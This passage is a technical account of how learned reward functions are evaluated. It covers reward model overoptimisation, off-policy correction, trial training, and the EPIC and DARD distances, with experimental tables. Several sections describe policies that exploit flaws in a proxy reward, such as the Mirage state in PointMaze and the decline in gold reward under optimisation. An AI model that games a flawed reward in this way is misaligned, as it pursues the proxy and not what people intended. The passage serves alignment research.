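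Held-out performance was still informative in these experiments. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance on held-out pairs, and optimising against them brought little gain. The team also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. These reward models learned from the same labeller and were used to optimise the same policy, so the finding does not justify comparing held-out scores from different test sets.

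In these runs, the KL penalty did not change the gold reward that a policy reached at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for a similar amount of optimisation, so a divergence that is safe for one method cannot be assumed safe for the other.

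The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold reward is itself a reward model. It cannot reveal cases where human labels differ from what people want, and the small models may share some of its mistakes. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It judged the results by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the decline.

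Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as √min(log M, B), where M is the number of comparisons and B is the allowed KL divergence. In the simplest version of their theory, the logarithm arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, and the best of 2M independent draws from a bell curve improves only as √log M. If this law holds, doubling the divergence that the data can support requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, whereas a real reward model generalises between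 similar answers. Even so, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

If the reward model fails on new kinds of answers, its accuracy should fall on test pairs drawn from the current policy. In the flawed-answer example, about 43% of the pairs drawn from the policy at β = 0.05 contain one flawed answer and one ordinary answer, and the reward model ranks all of these pairs wrongly.

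*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a small artificial task in which an action is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The network ranked pairs from the initial policy accurately. As training changed the policy, the network's accuracy on pairs from the current policy quickly fell, and the true reward rose and then declined.

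More data from the initial policy would not have solved the problem. A network that cannot represent the true reward exactly must have errors somewhere, and fitting puts them where the initial policy rarely goes. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve may be far from the curve elsewhere, no matter how many points are fitted.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore refit the reward model during training without collecting new labels. They weight each recorded pair by the probability of its two answers under the current policy divided by their probability under the initial policy. In the artificial task, three rounds of refitting brought the policy close to the optimum. But if no recorded pair contains an answer with a particular flaw, no choice of weights will teach the reward model about that flaw.

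Their language-model results are weaker evidence for this explanation. When they trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise posts, a gold reward model scored its summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with the correction and 62.9% without it, averaged over three runs. But for these experiments they report only win rates and gold scores, not accuracy on the policy's own answers. Their method also moves the reference policy used in the KL penalty, which accounts for much of the gain. In a single-run comparison, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, moving the reference alone gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The weights had little effect in these runs because the team raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted at most 1.4% more.

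A more expensive remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this for k rounds would raise the final gold reward by b·d·log k if each round followed the reinforcement-learning formula with the same constants, but they did not test this prediction.

The decline is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes training runs in which the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, was a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct.

 

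*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key that the judge had not seen. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the judge never overrated the policy's answers on average. A run of 100 steps is short. Only some tasks have an answer key, but for other tasks developers can do the same check by having people label a sample of the policy's latest answers.

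### The cost of trial training and its false negatives

The rollout method tests a reward on the behaviour that optimisation produces, which a fixed test set cannot do. Its most obvious drawback is that it is slow. Gleave and colleagues compared five reward functions in PointMass, where an agent moves along a line towards a target. They estimate that training policies for all five, with three random seeds each, would take just over four hours. EPIC, their method for comparing rewards directly, took 17 seconds in a quick version and just under two hours in a precise one. Rollouts take longer for language models. In one of the summarisation runs by Ackermann and colleagues, training the reward model took 42 minutes on eight GPUs, and reinforcement learning took 507 minutes.

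Trial training also produces false negatives, in which the reward is right but the algorithm fails to find a good policy for it. For example, if an agent learns from a shaped reward but not from the unshaped version, trial training will accept the shaped reward and reject the unshaped one, although both express the same goal.

When researchers know the true reward, they can train on it with the same algorithm to see whether the algorithm can solve the task. They can also take a policy they know to be good and compare its value under the learned reward with that of the trained policy. If the good policy scores higher, the algorithm failed to find a policy that does better on the learned reward. If it scores lower, the learned reward is at fault because it gives the worse policy a higher value.

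Training can also hide a real difference between two rewards. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy learned by comparing answers to the same question in groups of eight. In 57% of these groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, which gave the policy almost no usable signal under either reward. As a result, the more accurate reward improved the policy only partly.

### Wrong rewards that pass the trial

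False positives are more dangerous because they lead developers to trust a wrong reward. One example is the agent that learned the ranking A, C, B when the user's ranking was A, B, C. If the true values of A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0, the agent has zero regret in any trial where it can reach A. Repeating the trial doesn't reveal the error, because the trained agent never visits B or C. Once A becomes unreachable, the agent chooses C over B and its regret rises to 0.8, the largest possible in that situation.

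*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* describes a network trained to predict reward from an expert's moves in a grid. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached and covered a goal block, and 0 otherwise. By altering the images, the researchers found that the network had apparently learned instead to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. The two rules agree in the training environment because the only block disappears from view when the agent covers it. A held-out test with more moves from that environment would therefore not have distinguished them.

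Trial training did not distinguish them either, even in a changed environment. With two goal blocks in the grid, the network output about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly negative numbers otherwise. Those numbers are wrong, but reaching a block still scored highest, and policies trained on them earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

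### Fresh policies in PointMaze

A trial can also mislead when it examines the policy that trained alongside the reward. For example, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward from expert demonstrations by training a reward network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a policy called the generator. The generator, in turn, learns to earn high rewards from the network. If this works, the generator learns to imitate the expert.

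Gleave and colleagues tested the method in PointMaze, where an agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. They tried one reward network that took only states as input and another that also took actions. For each reward, they recorded the generator's true return, then trained fresh policies on the finished reward, with nine random seeds. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Generator | Fresh policies, same maze | Fresh policies, wall moved |
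|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The generators did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but policies trained from scratch on the same adversarial rewards did far worse. The training algorithm succeeded with the other three rewards, so a general failure of the algorithm cannot explain this. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversarial rewards are reasonable for the moves the generator makes but wrong for the different moves a policy trained from scratch makes. In terms of the bound, K is small for the generator and large for the policy trained from scratch.

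Rewards learned from preferences can fail in the same way. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using a reward that was still being learned from comparisons of the policy's behaviour. When they increased the policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same, its true return rose, but the true return of new policies trained on the finished reward fell. With the longer training, most comparisons showed good running, and the researchers suspect that the reward model learned too little about the bad behaviour every new policy starts with.

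In a simpler task, where the agent should stay inside one of two rooms, McKinney and colleagues found that averaging five reward networks removed the failures. With a single network, many fresh policies earned almost nothing because the network mistakenly gave very high rewards to some rarely visited states. The average had fewer extreme errors. The policy trained alongside the reward performed about the same in both cases, so its performance did not reveal the difference. The results show that such failures occur but not how common they are, since the environments were simple and the longer training did not have the same harmful effect in the two-room task.

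### Uses of the two tests, and what a direct comparison needs

Measuring held-out accuracy takes little compute and is still a useful way to reject reward models that have learned little. It is also informative when the policy will stay close to the test distribution, as in best-of-N sampling with a small N. Developers can make it more useful by testing on the current policy's answers and by reporting accuracy separately for the answers that the reward model scores highest. McKinney and colleagues cite a study by Bai and colleagues in which a reward model predicted human preferences less well among answers it scored highly, which are the answers that training makes more likely.

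Trial training is the right test of whether a particular policy behaves well in a particular setting. It can also expose errors that a fixed sample may miss. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for PointMaze that matches the true one except near a single state, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that state, but policies trained on this reward scored about −30. If developers plan to reuse a reward, the trial should start from fresh policies and include changed environments.

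Comparing two reward functions directly requires no training, so a bad optimiser cannot be mistaken for a bad reward. A useful distance should be zero between rewards that differ only in scale or shaping, and a larger distance should mean that more true value could be lost. Gleave and colleagues also require a pseudometric, a symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality and may be zero for two different functions. The triangle inequality lets researchers use a substitute for a true reward that is hard to evaluate. If the substitute is within 0.1 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.2 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.3 of the true one. They also require that the distance be quick to estimate, predict the results of training, and change little with the coverage distribution, the set of transitions or answers used in the comparison. The choice of coverage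 distribution still matters, because a comparison that includes no flawed answers cannot show that a reward model overrates them.

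## EPIC: comparing rewards after removing shaping and scale

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues, who proposed it, believe it was the first quantitative method to do so. EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form, a step called canonicalisation. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same standard form. EPIC then calculates the distance from the correlation between the two standard forms, which does not depend on their scale. The distance runs from 0, for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, to 1, for exact opposites.

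### Removing the shaping

For the step from s to s′ by action a, the standard version of a reward function R has the value

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Small letters stand for the step in question, and capital letters stand for random draws. S and S′ are two independent states from one chosen distribution, and A is an action from another. The term E[R(s, A, S′)] is therefore the average reward for leaving s with a random action and landing in a random state. If m(s) is this average and m̄ is the average of m over all states, the formula becomes

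C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

The two middle terms are potential shaping with m as the potential, and the last term is a constant. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, the standard version therefore expresses the same goal as R.

Let Φ̄ be the average of the potential Φ. If a designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, all four terms of the formula change.

| Term | Change due to shaping |
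|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The changes add up to zero because the average over transitions from s′ cancels the potential of the next state, the average over transitions from s cancels the potential of the current state, and the overall average cancels the remaining constants.

In the world with states A and B, we treat every state and action as equally likely. Under R2, the shaped reward that seems to keep the agent out of B, steps that start in A earn (0 + 6)/2 = 3 on average and steps that start in B earn (−10 − 4)/2 = −7, so the overall average is −2. The standard value of the step from A to B is therefore 6 + 0.5 × (−7) − 3 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5. The same calculation for every step and all four rewards gives this table.

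| Standard value | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.875 |
| A→B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.875 |
| B→A | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.375 |
| B→B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.375 |

R1 and R2 now both give −0.5 for arriving in A and 0.5 for arriving in B. R3's values have the opposite signs and a tenth of the magnitude.

### Removing the scale

The second step uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which is 1 when one quantity is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and −1 when the multiple is negative. The distance is

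D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

R1 and R2 have a correlation of 1 and an EPIC distance of 0. R1 and R3 have a correlation of −1 and an EPIC distance of 1, even though R3 is closer to R1 than R2 is in Euclidean distance. R4 has the same best policy as R1 but ranks some other policies differently. Its correlation with R1 is 0.93, and its EPIC distance from R1 is 0.19.

Because of the square root, the distance does not change linearly with the correlation. A distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.98, and a distance of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.5. Rewards with zero correlation are 0.71 apart, and a larger distance means that they tend to disagree about which steps are good.

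EPIC is a pseudometric, so the distance between R1 and R2 can be zero even when they are different functions. It is still symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, because it is half the root-mean-square distance between two variables, Z₁ and Z₂. These are the standard versions of R1 and R2, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (Z₁ − Z₂)² is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, which equals 4D².

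Researchers can also use the triangle inequality to rule out a reward model by comparing it with a substitute for the true reward that is easier to evaluate. If the substitute is within 0.1 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.5 from the substitute, the learned reward is at least 0.4 from the true one. Gleave and colleagues also suggest that when reward models are close together, researchers could inspect one with interpretability methods and apply some of the findings to the others.

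All of this depends on knowing how far the substitute is from the true reward, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance measures for data sets that include true rewards. Many benchmarks supply only a handwritten reference reward, which can be poor. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses EPIC to study how reward programs written by language models change between revisions. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid should walk or crawl, it found that scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reference reward as the better trained policies. A learned reward at distance zero from that reference would also reward this behaviour.

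### Differences that EPIC keeps

EPIC removes scaling and shaping but not S′-redistribution, so the slipping robot's two rewards generally have a positive EPIC distance. The omission is deliberate, because redistribution depends on the transition dynamics, and Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that remains meaningful when the dynamics change.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares two rewards, called Path and Cliff, for a grid of nine squares. When every move succeeds, both have the same best policy, so trial training could wrongly suggest that they are equivalent. When the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff changes. The agent then walks along the top row and accepts a penalty of 1, because a slip from the middle row could send it over a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, even though it was calculated with a coverage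 distribution in which no move slips.

EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics because the averages in its canonicalisation formula pair each state with a randomly chosen next state, even one the agent couldn't reach in a single step. The drawback is that the averages use a learned reward's values for steps unlike any in its training data, an objection that *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) later raised.

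### Choosing the coverage distribution

Computing EPIC requires choosing a coverage distribution, which determines how much each step contributes to the correlation, and state and action distributions, which determine the averages in the formula. If both the coverage distribution and the state distribution leave out a state, its rewards have no effect on the distance.

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad distributions, and part of their reason is a result about single errors. Suppose a reward function changes by an amount λ on just one transition, from x to x′ by action u. Let p(x), p(u) and p(x′) be the probabilities of the two states and the action. The shaping that canonicalisation applies then changes by at most

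λ(1 + γp(x)) · p(u) · p(x′).

With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.0025λ, so one wrong number barely changes the standard values of the other steps. If x′ and u each had probability 0.9, the same error could shift those values by more than 0.8λ.

Nobody can compute the averages exactly in large environments, so Gleave and colleagues sampled 32,768 transitions for the correlation and 32,768 state–action pairs for the averages, then evaluated the reward function on every combination of the two. This took only 65,536 steps in the environment but more than a billion evaluations of the reward. Using so many evaluations to limit environment steps is worthwhile for the small networks and simple formulas in their experiments, but would be much less so for a reward model with billions of parameters.

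### An upper bound on regret

Let R be the true reward and D its EPIC distance from a learned reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. At every time step, a policy optimal for the true reward and one optimal for the learned reward each make any given transition with at most K times its probability in the coverage distribution. K has the same role as in the one-step bound on held-out error, where it compared a policy's answers with the test set.

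The factor of 16 comes from three steps. The one-step argument limited the regret to 2K times the average error, and in a longer task the error can recur at every step, which multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ). The average difference between the rescaled rewards Z₁ and Z₂ is at most 2D, so the regret in rescaled units is at most 4KD/(1 − γ). Converting back to the units of the true reward multiplies this bound by the standard deviation of the true reward's standard version, which is at most 4‖R‖₂.

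That last bound holds only if the coverage distribution draws the state, the action and the next state independently, from the same distributions as the averages. Skalse and colleagues note that using different distributions for the two steps breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. In the PointMaze experiments below, Gleave and colleagues took coverage from the actual movements of policies, where the next state depends on the current one, so the bound doesn't strictly apply. The previous step in the derivation gives a bound that doesn't require independence. For any coverage distribution that satisfies the condition on K, the regret is at most 4KσD/(1 − γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward's standard version over that distribution.

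The bound can be very loose. In the A/B world there are eight combinations of state, action and next state. If all are equally likely, K is at most 8, because a policy could make one transition with certainty. For R1 as the true reward and R4 as the learned one, the bound is 16 × 8 × 0.71 × 0.19 / 0.5, or about 34. The actual regret is zero because the two rewards share a best policy. No policy in this world can have a regret above 2, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.011.

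Shaping the true reward also changes the bound without changing the regret. R1 and R2 express the same goal, but R2 has a root-mean-square size of 6.2, compared with 0.71 for R1, so using R2 as the true reward raises the bound from 34 to about 300. Skalse and colleagues later proved that EPIC is not sound for regret measured as a fraction of the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

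The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance goes to zero, as long as K stays fixed. Unlike trial training, it also provides a guarantee for untested environments, if the coverage distribution includes the steps the two policies would take there.

Continuous environments need a further assumption. A policy may follow a single exact path, and a coverage distribution spread over a continuous space gives that path a probability of zero, so the reward on it could take any value without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that neither reward changes faster than a fixed rate L as the state and action change. In place of K, their bound includes L times a measure of how far the coverage distribution is from the transitions the policies make. A reward with a narrow, high peak has a large L, so its guarantee is weak.

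### Why there is no lower bound

A large distance does not guarantee a large regret in every environment, whichever distance measure is used. For example, if the agent moves to a random state whatever it does, and the reward depends only on the state it reaches, then all policies have the same value. The regret is therefore zero for every pair of rewards, including R1 and R3, and any nonzero distance between R1 and R3 overstates the harm in that environment. A large EPIC distance indicates that the two rewards could lead to different behaviour, but whether they do depends on the environment.

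### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues built two distances to compare with EPIC because there were no established alternatives. One of them, episode-return correlation, applies the same Pearson distance as EPIC to the returns of whole episodes. It is simple, and it seems natural because the goal of training is to maximise expected return. It also ignores shaping if every episode begins in the same state and the task never ends, because shaping then shifts all returns equally.

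When episodes can start in different states, the correlation between their returns can give almost any answer. For example, an episode in the A/B world might start in A and stay, start in A and move to B for good, start in B and stay, or start in B and move to A for good. The returns of these four episodes, in order, are 0, 2, 2 and 0 under R1, and 0, 2, −8 and −10 under R2. The correlation is only 0.20, which puts the two rewards at a distance of 0.63 even though they have the same goal.

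Shaping can just as easily make rewards with opposite goals, such as R2 and R3, look similar. If we shape R3 with the same potential that turned R1 into R2, its four returns become 0, −0.2, −10.2 and −10. Their correlation with R2's returns is 0.98, and the distance is 0.11. The large difference between starting in A and starting in B, which no policy can influence, hides the small differences that depend on the policy.

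The other baseline, nearest point in the equivalence class, measures the smallest numerical difference between one reward and any version of the other produced by shaping and positive scaling. Only one of the two rewards may vary, because if both could, scaling them toward zero would make the result zero for any pair. To remove the scale of the fixed reward, Gleave and colleagues divide the result by the distance between that reward and a reward of zero everywhere.

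The fixed reward makes the measure asymmetric. In one undiscounted example, the agent always stays in its current state, one reward is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is 1 in both. The distance is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. The search is a bigger problem in practice, because outside small worlds it means training a neural network to find the best potential. A poor result may then reflect poor optimisation, which is the difficulty that direct comparison was supposed to avoid. In two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the estimates often exceeded 1, the theoretical maximum.

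### Equivalent rewards in PointMass

PointMass was a clean test because some of its rewards were equivalent by design. A sparse reward is 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of its target, and a dense reward adds shaping based on the distance to the target. Gleave and colleagues made versions of both with and without a penalty for strong acceleration, and sampled transitions from a policy that chose actions at random.

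EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001 between each sparse reward and its dense counterpart. For one such pair, nearest point gave 0.58 and return correlation gave 0.56. The error in return correlation arose because the starting position varied between episodes, and the error in nearest point came from its search. Nearest point also took more than eight hours for the 25 comparisons, and its 95% confidence intervals were up to 0.32 wide. The quick version of EPIC took seconds, and its intervals were no wider than 0.023.

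Return correlation captured a similarity in Hopper that EPIC did not. EPIC placed all running rewards about 0.71 from all backflipping rewards, as if they were unrelated. Return correlation placed them closer when both encouraged movement in the same direction. Gleave and colleagues suggest that return correlation may be attractive in some circumstances because it is easy to compute, but they warn against relying on it alone.

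### Distances and returns in PointMaze

The main prediction test used PointMaze, where new policies trained on adversarially learned rewards had failed. Gleave and colleagues measured each learned reward's distance from the true one under three kinds of coverage: from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at every step. They computed all the distances in the original maze. Returns closer to zero are better.

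| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
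| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small distances produced good policies and the two with large distances produced bad ones. This was also true in the maze with the moved wall, which was not used to calculate the distances and where policies from the original maze run straight into the wall. The adversarial reward that used both states and actions was more than 0.71 from the true reward under all three kinds of coverage, which means the two rewards were negatively correlated. This problem was not apparent from the policy trained alongside the reward.

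However, four rewards in two well-separated groups are modest evidence. They show that EPIC can distinguish a good reward from a very bad one, but not that it can rank two good ones. With the wall moved, policies trained on the preference-based reward did better than policies trained on the reward learned from labels, even though the preference-based reward was farther from the true one. They also did better than policies trained on the true reward, which averaged −6.59. Evidently, a slightly wrong reward can be easier to learn from than the true one, and a distance that ignores shaping isn't meant to detect this. Gleave and colleagues add some support by showing that, as each reward model trained, its distance from the true reward rose and fell closely with the regret of policies trained on it.

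EPIC also changed less with coverage than the baselines did. Its distance for each of the four learned rewards varied by less than a factor of two across coverage distributions, and the order of the rewards stayed the same. With random coverage, the nearest-point distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only adversarial reward as for the preference-based reward, but with expert coverage it was only twice as large. For return correlation, the same ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

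EPIC can also give misleading results when coverage is poor enough. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the reward learned from labels had a distance of 0.705 and the worst adversarial reward had a distance of 0.558, so the better reward looked worse. When they drew the parts of each state independently, which produced many physically impossible steps, the rewards were still ranked correctly, but the four distances narrowed to a range of 0.40 to 0.63.

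### The Mirage reward

Mirage, in the last row of the table, is the PointMaze reward that matches the true one except near a single state, where it is higher than at the goal. Gleave and colleagues designed it to make their own method fail. The "mirage" state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it. An expert is even less likely to reach it, because the state is far from the best route to the goal.

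With random coverage, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017, half that of the best learned reward. A developer who chose among these five rewards by that distance would have picked Mirage. With expert coverage, the distance was practically zero. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst adversarial reward, with an average true return of −30.4.

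Error bars would not have helped much. The 95% confidence interval for Mirage under random coverage ran from 0.003 to 0.035, so even its upper end was just below the distance of the best learned reward. The interval was unusually wide relative to the estimate, as one would expect if the result depended on a few visits to the mirage. But a reader who did not already suspect a problem could easily have been reassured by an upper bound of 0.035.

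The mixture exposed the problem because stretches of expert behaviour carried the agent around the wall, and stretches of random behaviour led it away from the goal, sometimes towards the mirage. The distance rose to 0.397, almost the same as for the state-only adversarial reward. The baseline distances also rose, from 0.035 under random coverage to 0.166 under the mixture for return correlation, and from 0.0007 to 0.597 for nearest point. The failure therefore came from the choice of transitions, and a different formula would not have prevented it.

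Mirage doesn't contradict the regret bound, because the bound weakens as the mirage becomes rarer, even though the EPIC distance D shrinks. Suppose a fraction p of the coverage transitions lie in the mirage, and the learned reward there is too high by h standard deviations. If p is small, D is roughly ½h√p. But a policy that settles in the mirage makes those transitions constantly, so K is at least 1/p, and the product KD in the bound is at least about h/(2√p). With h = 10 and p = 0.000001, D is about 0.005, while KD is at least about 5,000.

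The same limit applies to every black-box method, meaning one that uses only a reward function's outputs, not how it computes them. Two reward functions that agree on every tested transition will get the same result, whatever they do elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues say this limit also applies to trial training. Trial training did detect Mirage, because the learning algorithm seeks high rewards and so tends to visit places where the reward is too high. But it would miss a similar error that the algorithm didn't find during the trial, even if a stronger algorithm, or the same one in a changed environment, could reach it.

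Coverage therefore has to include transitions that an optimised policy might reach, and these are hard to know in advance. The mixture worked in PointMaze partly because the researchers had trained an expert on the true reward. Without an expert, a developer could train a policy on the learned reward and add its transitions to the coverage distribution. This would lose much of the time saved, but the comparison would then include the transitions that this policy takes. The comparison would still need a true reward, or a good substitute, to give those transitions their correct values.

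## Impossible and unseen transitions: DARD and SRRD

EPIC's averages include moves that no agent could make. A handwritten formula can give sensible rewards for such moves, but a learned reward function's outputs for them are unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. In a large environment, most pairs of states involve such a jump, so the averages meant to cancel the shaping are taken mostly over arbitrary numbers.

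### DARD: next states from a transition model

In that paper, Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the environment. The model can be a simulator or a network trained on recorded movements. The standard value of a step is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

A is a random action, S′ is a state reached by taking A in s, and S″ is a state reached by taking A in s′. DARD then turns the correlation between two standard rewards into a distance, as EPIC does.

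The averages of R(s′, A, S″) and R(s, A, S′) now contain only moves that the agent can make. The average of R(S′, A, S″) may still contain impossible moves, because the agent reaches S″ from s′ rather than from S′. Suppose a robot at a fork turns left or right and then stays in the room it enters. For the left turn, S″ is the left room, but S′ can be either room, so the average includes a jump from the right room to the left. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because S′ and S″ are at least close together.

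The mismatch also makes the shaping cancel. If a designer shapes the reward with a potential Φ, the averages over moves from s′ and s cancel Φ(s′) and Φ(s) but leave γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(S′). The last average cancels this remainder. If it used the states that actually follow S′, their potentials would generally differ from those of S″, and some shaping would remain.

DARD uses more reliable reward values than EPIC, but unlike EPIC, it depends on the dynamics. If a door is locked during the comparison and open in deployment, DARD may never query the rewards for walking through it. Wulfe and colleagues agree that someone who doesn't know the dynamics could justifiably treat two rewards as different when they disagree only on transitions that are currently impossible. They intend DARD for physical settings such as robotics, where the dynamics are unlikely to change much.

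Errors in the transition model never make two rewards look different if they differ only by shaping and scale, because the shaping terms cancel under any model. For other pairs, errors can exaggerate or hide differences. A model that predicts impossible transitions can make two rewards look different even when they agree on all possible ones. A driving model that never predicts collisions can hide a disagreement about collisions, unless the coverage data include collisions.

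### Tests in two simulated environments

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers towards a goal among moving balls, and in Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. They compared five rewards with the true one, trained policies on each, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. The table gives distances from the true reward, computed using a policy that acts at random for coverage.

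| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from labels on shuffled moves | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Learned from labels on real moves | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
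| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the unshaped true reward earned 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC fails on the reward with noise. It gives the same distance as a plain correlation without canonicalisation, because the noise averages out to about zero and so EPIC's averages remove almost none of the shaping.

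The two rewards learned from labels give the clearest evidence about the cause. For one of them, the researchers shuffled actions and next states during training, so the network learned from the kinds of transitions EPIC queries. In Bouncing Balls, that network's EPIC distance was 0.014, against 0.690 for the network trained on real transitions, although policies trained on the two rewards did equally well. This gap is large partly by design, because the researchers gave the networks input features that become extreme when the balls teleport. In Reacher, where the networks received the plain state and action, the gap was smaller but still large.

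EPIC also ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order in Reacher. It placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from real labelled moves, although the preference-based reward produced much worse policies. DARD ranked the two correctly in both environments, under both random and expert coverage. However, its distances in Reacher, 0.050 and 0.064, barely reflect the large gap between the returns, 82 and 33.

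A broader test used 128 versions of the Reacher reward with random weights on its three components. Small DARD distances generally corresponded to high returns. Most of the rewards with a small distance but a low return were sparse, and the training algorithm needed more time on them, so the low returns came from undertrained policies rather than flawed rewards.

Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model barely changed most distances. The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the distance for the reward learned from real moves fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model exaggerated small movements near the target, so it placed the arm clearly outside the target zone, where rewards are easier to predict.

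DARD did badly in PointMaze, the environment in which EPIC had separated good learned rewards from bad ones. With random coverage, a reward learned from labels had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. Each step in PointMaze is so short that neighbouring moves have almost the same reward. If neighbouring rewards differ by 0.01 and a learned reward has errors of 0.05, the errors hardly matter when rewards range from 0 to 1 across the maze. But after DARD subtracts the rewards of neighbouring moves, the errors are larger than the differences that remain. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

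PointMaze was also an easy case for EPIC because the true reward there depends only on the current state and action. Learned rewards therefore tend to ignore the next state, and impossible next states have little effect on EPIC distances. EPIC's success in PointMaze is weak evidence that it works for learned rewards that depend on the next state.

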